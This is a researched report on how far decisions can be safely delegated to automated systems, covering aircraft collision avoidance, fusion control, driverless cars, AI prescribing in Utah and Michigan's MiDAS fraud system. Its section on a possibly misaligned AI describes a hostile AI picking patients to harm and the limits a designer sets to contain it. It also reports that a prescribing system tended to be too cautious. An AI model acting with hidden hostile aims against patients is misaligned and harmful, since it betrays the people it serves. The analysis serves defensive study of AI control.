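The contest that Ladner and colleagues described still uses these properties, as a set of 186 problems. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, whereas contestants now have 116 seconds for each. Verification software can be wrong. The program that came fourth overall solved 2,637 problems in the main part of the contest, but gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. It is still a long-term goal to require the software to supply a proof whenever it finds that a property holds, as Lean does for theorems.

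Even a correct proof of all ten properties would not show that the aircraft avoid each other. Each property concerns a single piece of advice, but whether the aircraft collide depends on how they move in response to successive pieces of advice. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore argued that verification must include the aircraft's motion.

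Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for the 45 networks. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid and started from every possible near-collision, defined as two aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. They then worked backwards, one second at a time, to check whether any flight could have led to one. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed advice instantly, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed.

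Within a minute, they found near-collisions that also occurred with the original, unrounded inputs. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. Ordinary testing rarely reveals such cases. When Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million random flights with both aircraft at the same height, they found an average of 17 near-collisions.

They then looked for narrower conditions in which the system was safe, and proved that the version with rounded inputs avoided every near-collision when the aircraft flew at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, the original version could fail. The failures show that a network can pass many checks on its advice and still steer an aircraft into danger, but they are not evidence against later versions of ACAS Xu, because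 these networks were an early prototype.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method much closer to listing everything. The team, at the German Aerospace Center, worked with simplified, open-source systems related to ACAS Xu and ran their networks on every entry in the original table. They stored each mistake in a smaller table, which the system checks before using a network. In the horizontal version, the networks alone were right for 99.65 per cent of entries, and the whole system took up less than 5 megabytes.

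This system agrees with the original table at every listed point, but real aircraft also fly between those points, where the system uses the advice for the nearest one. The braking inequality has no such gaps. A realistic system would also need a much longer list. Each part of the horizontal version covers about 54,000 points, and Christensen and colleagues estimated that covering the full range of conditions for ACAS Xu would require about 1.2 billion. Agreement with the table also doesn't prove that the table's advice prevents collisions.

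### Controlling fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that produces nuclear fusion by using magnetic fields to confine a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. Instabilities can grow within milliseconds, according to *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), so operators have to delegate control to an automatic system.

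*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) describes a learned controller on a machine run by the Chinese company ENN. Stretching the plasma vertically improves its confinement, but any drift up or down then grows exponentially unless magnetic coils correct it. In a recent series of 251 discharges (short runs of plasma), 38 per cent ended in a disruption, or sudden loss of confinement, and vertical drift caused most of those with an identified cause.

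Xing and colleagues trained the controller in a simulator that combined physical equations with data from earlier discharges. The controller then took over during more than ten real discharges and kept the plasma stable while in control. In seven representative discharges, its average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, comparable to the conventional controller's, and it used the coils less.

This track record does not prove that a safe region exists, and a dozen or so discharges are weak evidence about rare failures. The simulator treats the plasma as a rigid body, which it is not, and the team added a correction for persistent errors to compensate for such differences. People who run an experimental machine may accept this because they already lose many discharges, much as Knight's champagne maker loses bottles, but a severe disruption can damage the machine.

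In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (November 2026), Sonker, Hu and colleagues took on the harder task of controlling how temperature and rotation vary across the plasma in DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Physics-based simulators cannot predict these reliably, and practising on the real machine would be too dangerous and expensive. The researchers therefore trained neural networks on about 16,000 past discharges to predict the plasma's behaviour, and let the controller practise on those predictions.

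The sensors caused a separate problem, because the training data were smooth reconstructions that physicists had made after each discharge, whereas a controller has to work with noisier live readings. Sonker and colleagues trained another network to convert the reconstructions into realistic live readings for the controller to train on. They then ran the controller on DIII-D and reported that it was feasible to use there, even when conditions were difficult for the equipment that heats and shapes the plasma.

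A proof that this controller had a safe region would apply to the predicted plasma, so engineers would still have to show how far the real plasma could depart from the prediction. The networks' training data also cover more than a decade, during which the operators upgraded DIII-D's sensors, control equipment and inner wall, so many of the discharges took place in a machine that differs from today's.

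## Driverless cars and the conditions they are allowed to drive in

Companies that make driverless cars have much the same problem as the engineers at DIII-D, since evidence about how a car drives may not hold once conditions change. They deal with it by stating the conditions they designed the car to drive in, called its operational design domain (ODD). At the edge of its ODD, the car must hand over control to a person or stop.

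An operational design domain (ODD) lists the conditions a car may drive in rather than the possible outcomes of its decisions. A car that stays on dry city streets in daylight may still meet a child chasing a ball or a driver going the wrong way, and nobody can list everything that might follow. The industry therefore doesn't meet a strict rule that all possible outcomes be listed, but it does have written limits and a duty to detect when a car crosses them.

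### Describing the domain and watching for its edge

Under the draft UN rules summarized in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must describe a car's operational design domain (ODD), covering geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting, and other traffic. Each attribute has a range of permitted values, and some ranges depend on the values of other attributes. For example, a company might allow heavy rain on city streets but not on freeways. If *x* is the full set of values at a given moment and *D* is the set of permitted combinations, the car is inside its ODD when *x* belongs to *D*.

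A driverless car has to check as it drives that conditions are still ones it is allowed to drive in. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) works through this check for automated trucks that travel between depots. The truck must measure the conditions correctly, recognise when they fall outside the permitted ones, and then carry out a manoeuvre that ends in a stop. The paper suggests counting how often the manoeuvre, once triggered, ends in the intended stop. This is a useful measure of the last step, but it leaves out every case where the truck fails to notice that conditions are no longer permitted, because no manoeuvre begins.

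According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), monitoring can also detect that a car is approaching a limit and restrict what it does before its driving becomes unsafe. For instance, the car might slow down as the rain gets heavier. If it has to stop driving itself, the two options in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) are to let a human safety driver take over or to slow down under control and stop.

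The manufacturer sets the boundary of the ODD. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, argued that manufacturers have a strong incentive to define it precisely, because a loosely defined ODD leaves them with more to test. But manufacturers also have a commercial reason to make it wide, since a driverless taxi earns money only where it can drive. Consumer Reports (2026) wanted someone independent to assess manufacturers' safety claims, so that the company would not be the only judge of whether its car was safe enough.

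### The UN and European rules

UN Regulation No. 185 covers the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems. The UN's forum on vehicle rules adopted it in June 2026, but it is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

The forum wrote a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Its draft required a system to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The system must not cause a collision, and it must detect and respond to whatever is relevant to driving, obey traffic rules, and try to reduce the severity of any crash it cannot avoid. According to UN News (2026), the adopted rules set the same human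 benchmark and include duties to record safety data and monitor vehicles after they go on sale.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises an explanation by SAE, an engineering standards body, that a car leaving its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in, must aim to stop in a safe location while complying with traffic rules. This duty applies whether or not the system relies on a person to take over. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also records that several European countries and Canada proposed a rule in October for systems that do rely on a person. Under the proposal, the system should stop the car itself if the person is not suitably engaged when the time for taking over runs out.

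The guidance document that accompanies the two texts adds no obligations of its own. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* reports that, in the passage on operation outside the ODD, a compromise replaced the word "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions", which doesn't imply that anyone broke a rule. According to GlobalAutoRegs, another passage covers expansion to new places. A company may not need to change the ODD if a new area falls within it, but it must amend its safety case (its documented argument that the system is safe enough) if local traffic laws or driving habits differ from those it has shown the system can handle.

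These rules contain few pass-or-fail tests. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use, as a UN co-chair explained in minutes that accompany GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that nobody can yet measure the "competent and careful" standard. It also said an absolute ban on causing collisions is unachievable because sensors can be obscured and other road users are unpredictable.

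*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) introduced EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles. *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes the European duties in similar terms to the UN's. The system must recognise the limits of its ODD and its own technical faults, handle every reasonably foreseeable traffic situation inside the ODD, and be able to stop the car in a way that reduces the risk of a crash. The EU also limits exposure directly by letting a manufacturer register no more than 1,500 vehicles of one type a year under its small-series scheme.

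The European Commission lifted that limit first for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) restricts the system to 30 km/h and normally lets it start and finish only in parking spaces or designated transfer areas. The system must avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in the car's path, and must stop the car immediately if it recognises damage or misuse.

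A car park is about as close to a closed domain as driving gets. Its operator controls the layout and can restrict who enters, and a car braking at 5 m/s² from 30 km/h stops in about 7 m. Even here, the Commission allowed for situations missing from its list. The operating manual must include strategies for unexpected incidents, and approval authorities can add scenarios to the standard tests.

### Waymo on California's freeways

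Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, operates in 15 US cities. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo said the incident caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). In another incident, on Interstate 280, a driver filmed a Waymo car trying to pass a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers use their vehicles to slow or hold back the traffic behind them.

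California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the order applied to both Waymo's commercial and driverless-testing permits. A DMV spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) blamed "recurring incursions" into zones where construction workers, vehicles and equipment were present. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city that had them. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second time in 2026 that the company had halted them in California.

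Waymo cars had already driven into active construction zones on 18 May. Restrictions and corrective actions followed, and TechCrunch reported in June that the company was recalling nearly 4,000 robotaxis to keep it from happening again. The Route 101 incident came less than six months after the May incidents. The DMV's new restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has effectively corrected the problem, so the department must decide what counts as effective.

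The DMV and Waymo told the press where the cars went, but not what the cars detected or whether Waymo's ODD for freeways included construction closures. The cars may have missed the cones and signs, or detected them and misjudged which lanes were closed. If the ODD excluded closures, the cars left their domain and either didn't detect this or didn't respond properly, so Waymo would need better monitoring. If it included them, the cars failed at something Waymo had designed them to do. Even a perfect ODD monitor would have given them no reason to stop, so Waymo would need to improve their driving.

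The DMV's remedy works in either case because it replaces a boundary that is hard to detect with one that is easy to detect. A car can find a freeway on a map, but a closure can appear overnight, so the car has to recognise it from cones, signs and lights, or rely on someone to report it. The remedy also means that Waymo loses all its freeway trips, though the great majority would presumably have met no closure.

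The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is also considering chapters on work zones and interactions with emergency responders for its new voluntary guidance (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The public can comment on the topics until July 2027.

### What 270 million miles can show

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. This is strong evidence against the claim that people should delegate only when they can list every outcome. No one can list everything that might happen on a public road, yet passengers appear to be considerably safer with the machine and can rely on the odds, as Knight's fire insurer does.

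But an average can hide a dangerous exception. Let *q* be the share of miles that a car drives outside its ODD, and let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be its crash rates per mile inside and outside. Its average crash rate is then

(1 − *q*) × *r*₁ + *q* × *r*₂.

Suppose a car drives one mile in a million outside its ODD and is a thousand times more likely to crash there. This raises its average crash rate by about a tenth of one per cent, too little to notice in a figure like Waymo's. The Route 101 incident injured nobody, so it would not have affected that figure even if it had happened before June. But for the construction workers, the risk from a car inside the closure matters much more than the average.

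The record also sets only a loose limit on how often failures that have never been seen might happen. Suppose a failure has a fixed chance *p* in each mile, independently of other miles. The chance of seeing none in 270 million miles is about *e*^(−270,000,000*p*), which falls below 5 per cent only if *p* is more than about one in 90 million. A failure that happens on average once every billion miles would have about a 76 per cent chance of going unseen over that distance. People might accept that rate for a minor collision but not for one that kills a road crew.

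It is generous to assume that the failures are independent, because cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, much as the purchasing agents did. Three cars entering one closure may be one failure repeated three times. The average is also a poor guide to freeway driving if most of the 270 million miles were on city streets.

Consumer Reports pointed out that crash counts mean little without the number of miles driven. It also wanted each crash report to state whether the system had left its ODD, whether it had tried to stop, and whether anyone had assisted it remotely. If companies also reported exits that did not end in a crash, regulators could estimate the risk of each exit directly instead of trying to infer it from an average across all miles driven.

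### Conditions that nobody listed

More data would not complete the list of conditions, because an ODD describes the road through chosen attributes, and a new hazard may not correspond to any of them. For example, when a police officer holds back traffic during a traffic break, the weather, road type and speed limit can all be within their permitted ranges. A monitor with no attribute for traffic breaks would not detect a problem. The company can add that attribute afterwards, but it cannot control what other road users will do next.

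The listed attributes also combine in too many ways to test. Twenty attributes with five possible values each give about 95 trillion combinations. Regulators do not require a system to handle every situation. A driver-assistance regulation in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, describes automated driving systems as able to manage all situations "reasonably expected" within their ODD.

Engineers can reply that the list doesn't have to be complete if the car has a safe default, which is to treat anything it doesn't recognise as outside its operational design domain (ODD) and stop. For example, the car can stop for a mattress in the road without knowing what a mattress is. This applies Reiter's closed-world assumption cautiously, because a gap in the list causes a needless stop rather than a crash. Stopping serves the same purpose as the simple backup controller in a Simplex design.

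Stopping in unfamiliar situations works only if the car can detect that a situation is unfamiliar, which is hard in itself. The car must also still have time to stop, and stopping must be less dangerous than continuing.

The last requirement affects how cautious the car should be. Suppose continuing does no harm if the car is inside its ODD and an expected harm of *c* if it is outside, while stopping does an expected harm of *s* in either case. If the car's probability of being outside is *p*, it should stop when

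*p* × *c* > *s*.

If *c* is 50 and *s* is 1, as it might be on a quiet street, the car should stop once *p* exceeds 2 per cent. If *s* is 20, as it might be in a fast lane, it should keep going until *p* exceeds 40 per cent. A car that stopped at every slight doubt would endanger and obstruct other people, especially if many cars did so at once. Under the EU's parking rules, if a temporary location error makes a car appear to have left its ODD, the car may continue as soon as it confirms that it is still inside.

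### When stopping is dangerous

SAE defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) avoids calling this a "safe condition", because even the least risky stop available may be riskier than people will accept.

Stopping in its lane can be a reasonable default for a driverless car in a city but deadly on a freeway. Suppose a driver travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) takes 1.5 seconds to react to a stationary car ahead and then brakes at 6 m/s². The driver covers 45 m before braking and another 75 m before stopping, 120 m in total. If a bend hides the stationary car until it is 100 m away, the driver hits it at about 15 m/s (35 mph). At 13 m/s, a typical city speed, the same driver would need only about 34 m to stop.

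Stopping can also be the wrong response at low speed. A car that stops inside a construction closure may be in the path of trucks and machinery, and one that stops on a railway crossing or outside a fire station creates a hazard. In a traffic break, the car should slow down and stay behind the officers. It can best respond to a closure before entering it, while it can still change lanes or take an earlier exit.

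Alternatively, a car can keep enough ability in reserve to reach a better place to stop. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* cites Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that the timing of the manoeuvre and the choice of where to stop affect safety after a fault. A car that can still steer and see ahead might drive slowly to the hard shoulder or the next exit. However, it may then have to drive for a while in conditions it was not designed for, which the stop was meant to prevent.

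A remote driver could take over instead, but only with a reliable connection. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* describes how patchy network coverage can split the area where remote driving is possible into "ODD-Islands". A car that gets into difficulty between two islands would have to handle the problem without a remote driver.

Regulators may not learn how often cars stop in unsafe places. Under Regulation No. 185, manufacturers must report when a car needed to make this kind of stop and failed. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records SAE's observation that manufacturers need not report a car that stopped in an unsafe place, and that the regulation doesn't define an unsafe place. A car that stopped just beyond a blind bend on a freeway could count as a success.

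## Prescribing from a fixed list of medicines

A driverless car may have nowhere safe to stop when it reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for. An AI system that prescribes medicine is usually better placed, because it can refer the patient to a doctor instead of prescribing. Utah has authorised several such systems, each limited to a fixed list of medicines. The state waives particular licensing rules for each company, initially for up to a year.

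### What the systems may prescribe

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes medicine for mild to moderate acne. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), adults in Utah fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a first prescription.

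According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI may choose only low-risk medicines applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not order oral medicines. It must also block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, have severe acne, or have a known reason to avoid the medicines. The office calls these rules "hard stops". In *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Nolla told ASCO AI in Oncology that the system can only select from pathways approved beforehand and cannot improvise a treatment.

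An earlier scheme, run by the company Doctronic, covers far more medicines but only renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Its terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The original list had about 190 medicines, including vitamin D, antidepressants and apixaban, which prevents blood clots. The AI may renew these for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not change a dose, start a new treatment or renew a controlled substance.

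To get a renewal, a patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system checks pharmacy records for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and laboratory tests. It must refer the case to a physician if the records show a different dose, the information conflicts, or the case falls outside established guidelines. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

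In both schemes, physicians check less as the number of patients grows.

| Stage of review | Nolla (acne) | Doctronic (renewals, original terms) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | Two physicians approve every case, for the first 100 patients | A physician reviews every case, for the first 250 patients |
| After it goes out | A physician reviews every case, for up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case, for the next 1,000 patients |
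| Long term | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month | Physicians review a 5–10% sample each month |

### Known risks without a complete list

These systems choose from a fixed set of prescriptions, but nobody can list everything a prescription might lead to. A patient might react badly to a cream, use far too much of it, or turn out not to have acne. The company with five approved letters had the same problem. But with the medicines, researchers had measured the common harms of each one, in trials and in years of ordinary use, before it joined the list. A prescriber is therefore much like Knight's fire insurer, with usable odds but no complete list of what can go wrong.

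When the state decides what to allow, it considers how much harm a mistake could do and how hard that harm would be to reverse, not whether the outcomes can be listed. It is less willing to test a use if the possible harm is severe or hard to reverse. Acne creams are low-risk by both measures, since their usual side effects are mild and a patient can stop using them.

However, the measured odds apply only if the AI gives each medicine to the kind of patient it was tested on. Suppose someone spends three months putting acne cream on a skin cancer. The cream may do no harm, but the delay in treatment could do harm, and no trial of the cream would have counted it as a side effect. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, argued in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that leaving basic acne to AI would free dermatologists to treat melanoma. That benefit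 depends on the AI referring the patients who need a dermatologist.

Even a common, well-understood medicine can be risky. Apixaban can cause serious bleeding, but a patient who runs out of it may have a stroke, so renewing and refusing both carry risks. Utah has since removed two medicines from Doctronic's list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones, and butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming.

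### What 100 or 500 patients can establish

Staged review is meant to show whether the AI makes few enough mistakes to need less checking. As with Waymo's miles, even a perfect record sets only a loose limit on the true error rate. If mistakes are independent of each other, the limit after *n* cases, at 95 per cent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is roughly 3/*n*. A perfect record over 100 cases is therefore compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3 per cent, and a perfect record over 500 with about 0.6 per cent. At that second rate, 10,000 patients would receive about 60 wrong decisions.

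To advance, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state, which also requires that the system has missed no hard stops. Five disagreements in the first 100 cases would meet the agreement threshold, but that result is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10 per cent. The absence of serious adverse events would also reveal little about rare ones. If one patient in 10,000 suffers such an event, there is a 95 per cent chance of seeing none among 500 patients.

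When a physician and the AI disagree, the AI isn't always wrong. Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, that physicians agreed with Doctronic's system as often as they agreed with each other, and that the system tended to be too cautious. But a physician who is given the same photographs and answers as the AI can miss the same thing, so their agreement doesn't prove that the decision was right.

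The mix of cases also matters. Doctronic's original terms counted the first 250 patients together, whatever they were taking. If 240 of them had renewed statins and ten had renewed apixaban, a perfect record would still have been compatible with an error rate as high as 26 per cent for apixaban. The state later changed the terms to require 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines before that group can advance, which lowers the figure to about 1.2 per cent per group. Utah also set higher thresholds for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports them as more than 98 per cent agreement over the first 250 requests and 99 per cent over the next 1,000.

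In the last stage, an error may go unnoticed because nobody reviews the case. Suppose 10,000 prescriptions in one month include ten errors that no patient or pharmacist has noticed. A 10 per cent sample would miss all ten about 35 per cent of the time. Nolla's physicians will also review every case that involves a side effect or a referral, but a missed skin cancer might lead to neither for months.

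All these figures describe one system treating one kind of patient. Fadul hopes eventually to treat patients as young as 13, and a perfect record with 500 adults would be weaker evidence about teenagers. It would also be weaker evidence about the AI after a substantial update.

### Objections from doctors

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned of the Doctronic scheme only after it had launched. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking for its immediate suspension. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient before every refill, because doses may need adjusting and the patient may have developed new side effects or drug interactions (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Without this reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. On this view, renewing a prescription unchanged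 is a new clinical decision, even though it looks like the safest option on the list.

Officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician still reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, that the AI asked about side effects and whether the medicine was still working, and that patients had to see a physician at regular intervals. The physician's review was a good reason not to suspend the scheme that month, but it does not justify the later stages, in which physicians stop reviewing cases beforehand. In those stages, the state has to rely on the AI's questions, the regular visits and the evidence from earlier cases. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on new proposals.

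Drug Topics (2026) quoted pharmacists' objection that Doctronic's system cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure medicine, whereas a pharmacist can. Doctronic had partly answered this in its proposal by pointing out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. The AI may therefore ask some patients more questions than they get now, although their blood pressure goes unmeasured either way.

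Doctronic also argues that delay is dangerous. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare, in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. Faster renewals could prevent only the deaths caused by a prescription running out, not those caused by patients forgetting their pills or choosing not to take them.

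Missed diagnoses are a greater concern with Nolla, because a patient who asks for a renewal has already seen a clinician and a new acne patient may not have. Doctronic's proposal includes a study of 500 urgent-care video or phone consultations, in which its AI and the clinician chose the same leading diagnosis in 81 per cent of cases. Their treatment plans matched in 99.2 per cent, so a different diagnosis often led to the same treatment. Experts who reviewed the cases with different diagnoses judged the AI's performance better in 36 per cent of them. The study tested a different system on different complaints, so it is only indirect evidence about acne.

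Nolla's own safeguard is a weekly check-in, after which patients who aren't improving go to a clinician. This could catch a wrong diagnosis within weeks if the patient keeps answering and the problem is visible by then.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs review by the FDA, the federal drug and device regulator. Utah says its agreements waive only state rules, but that doesn't settle whether federal law allows the system.

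### If the AI may be misaligned

The error-rate calculation assumes that the AI behaves the same way when fewer people are checking. A misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with those of the people using it, might not. In the June 2026 version of *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang work out how to delegate a risky treatment to an AI that may be misaligned.

In their model, treating a patient is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it harms, and not treating them is worth 0. The designer, who decides how much to delegate, divides patients into groups, perhaps by age, and knows the share *p* of each group that the treatment would help. Without AI, the designer would treat everyone in a group if *p* is at least one half and nobody otherwise. An AI with more information about each patient could make better choices than this, or deliberately make worse ones.

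The designer can fix the share of each group that will receive the treatment, so that the AI chooses only which patients in the group get it. The designer can also restrict the AI's information, which limits how sure it can be that the treatment would help or harm a particular patient. Neither limit requires the designer to understand the AI's reasoning.

Suppose the treatment would help 40 per cent of patients in a group. In the best case, the AI is aligned and its information is as useful as the limits allow. In the worst case, the AI is hostile and the information helps it do harm. The average value per patient is as follows.

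| What the designer allows | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation, so nobody receives the treatment | 0 | 0 |
| The AI treats 40%, with unrestricted information | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| The AI treats 25%, and cannot identify anyone whose chance of benefiting is below 20% | 0.25 | −0.15 |

In the last row, the worst a hostile AI can do is pick patients who have a 20 per cent chance of benefiting and lose 0.6 each on average. The restriction lowers the best-case result by 0.15 and raises the worst-case result by 0.25.

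Fudenberg and Liang proved that the best restrictions limit at most one kind of evidence. If the treatment would harm most of a group, the designer should never limit evidence that it will help a particular patient, because an aligned AI needs that evidence to find the few who would benefit. The designer may limit evidence that the treatment will harm a particular patient, because a hostile AI would use it to find the patients it could hurt most. If the treatment would help most of a group, the reverse holds, because an aligned AI then has to find the few who should go without.

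The designer also has to decide which groups to delegate. Someone who cares mostly about the worst case should delegate only groups where *p* is close to one half. As they accept more downside, they should also delegate groups with more certain outcomes. In the group where the treatment helps 40 per cent of patients, some delegation is worthwhile as long as the designer gives the worst case less than about 83 per cent of the weight. Where it helps only 10 per cent, that limit falls to about 56 per cent. With very little information, even a hostile AI has to pick patients whose chance of benefiting is nearly 40 per cent in the first group and nearly 10 per cent in the second.

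Utah could monitor something like the first limit, since Doctronic must report each month how many requests its system accepts and denies. The total could look normal even if the system chose patients poorly, so the model also restricts the information the AI receives. But doctors need detailed information to notice side effects and interactions, so withholding it from the AI could make unintentional mistakes more likely.

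The model also applies to other yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant bail or benefits. It protects the designer because no patient can lose more than 1, however hostile the AI is. But it allows only two results for a treated patient, so a rash and a fatal bleed count as the same loss. Its limits are therefore better suited to acne creams than to drugs like apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding.

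## Yes-or-no decisions about people

Software that checks unemployment claims for fraud has only two possible outputs, fraud or no fraud. Like the longer list of Nolla's acne medicines, this list covers what the system can choose but not what can happen afterwards. Someone accused of fraud may pay, appeal, go bankrupt or lose a home, and other people who hear about it may be afraid to claim benefits they are owed. Trials had measured the usual side effects of the acne medicines, but nobody runs trials to measure the effects of false accusations.

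### How Michigan's system found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The agency was short of money. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor thought the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

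MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the process based on the plaintiffs' complaint. Claimants reported their income week by week, but MiDAS spread a person's total pay for a quarter evenly over the weeks. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job, and truthfully reports no income for the other eight weeks. MiDAS would calculate an income of $500 for every week, so the eight truthful reports would look false.

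MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, which did not explain the suspicion. One question asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits. Certain answers led automatically to a finding of fraud, and so did failing to reply within ten days. The questionnaires went to online accounts. Because MiDAS searched six years of past claims, many of the people it contacted were no longer on benefits and had no reason to log in.

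A claimant could therefore also stay silent, which the agency had decided in advance to count as guilt. This resembles Reiter's closed-world assumption, but the agency had no control over whether claimants read their messages.

After a finding of fraud, claimants had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount. Someone who had received $4,000 would owe $20,000 before interest. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding only after the deadline.

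### What happened to the people accused

According to the complaint, Patti Jo Cahoo learned of a 2014 fraud finding in 2015, when the agency turned down her new claim, and she was later evicted. Kristen Mendyk filed for bankruptcy. Carr adds that others lost homes to foreclosure or had cars repossessed, and that some were still failing credit checks years later. The accusations also made it harder for people to find work, which could keep them in need of the benefits they had lost.

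The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. He sued on 9 September 2015. Three weeks later, having concluded that he had been entitled to all his benefits and had concealed nothing, the agency declared its earlier findings "null and void". It then returned his money.

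The agency could reverse a debt like Bauserman's by refunding the money, but a refund would not return an evicted tenant to her home. A model like Fudenberg and Liang's would not reflect this difference, because every harm in it counts as the same loss.

### How often the findings were wrong

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that the state had checked some of them and found 93 per cent of those wrong. According to the complaint, the state checked 22,427 cases.

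The completed review gave a lower figure. According to Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the cases involved 49,910 people. Software alone had decided 40,195 of the cases that nobody appealed, and the state reversed 85 per cent of those fraud findings, or about 34,000. The software had referred another 22,589 cases to an investigator, and the state reversed 44 per cent of those.

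The state said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. "Fraud" and "no fraud" cover every case, but the list is too coarse, a problem that also arises with Savage's small worlds. Someone who makes an honest mistake should repay the money without the fourfold penalty, and MiDAS often put such people under "fraud".

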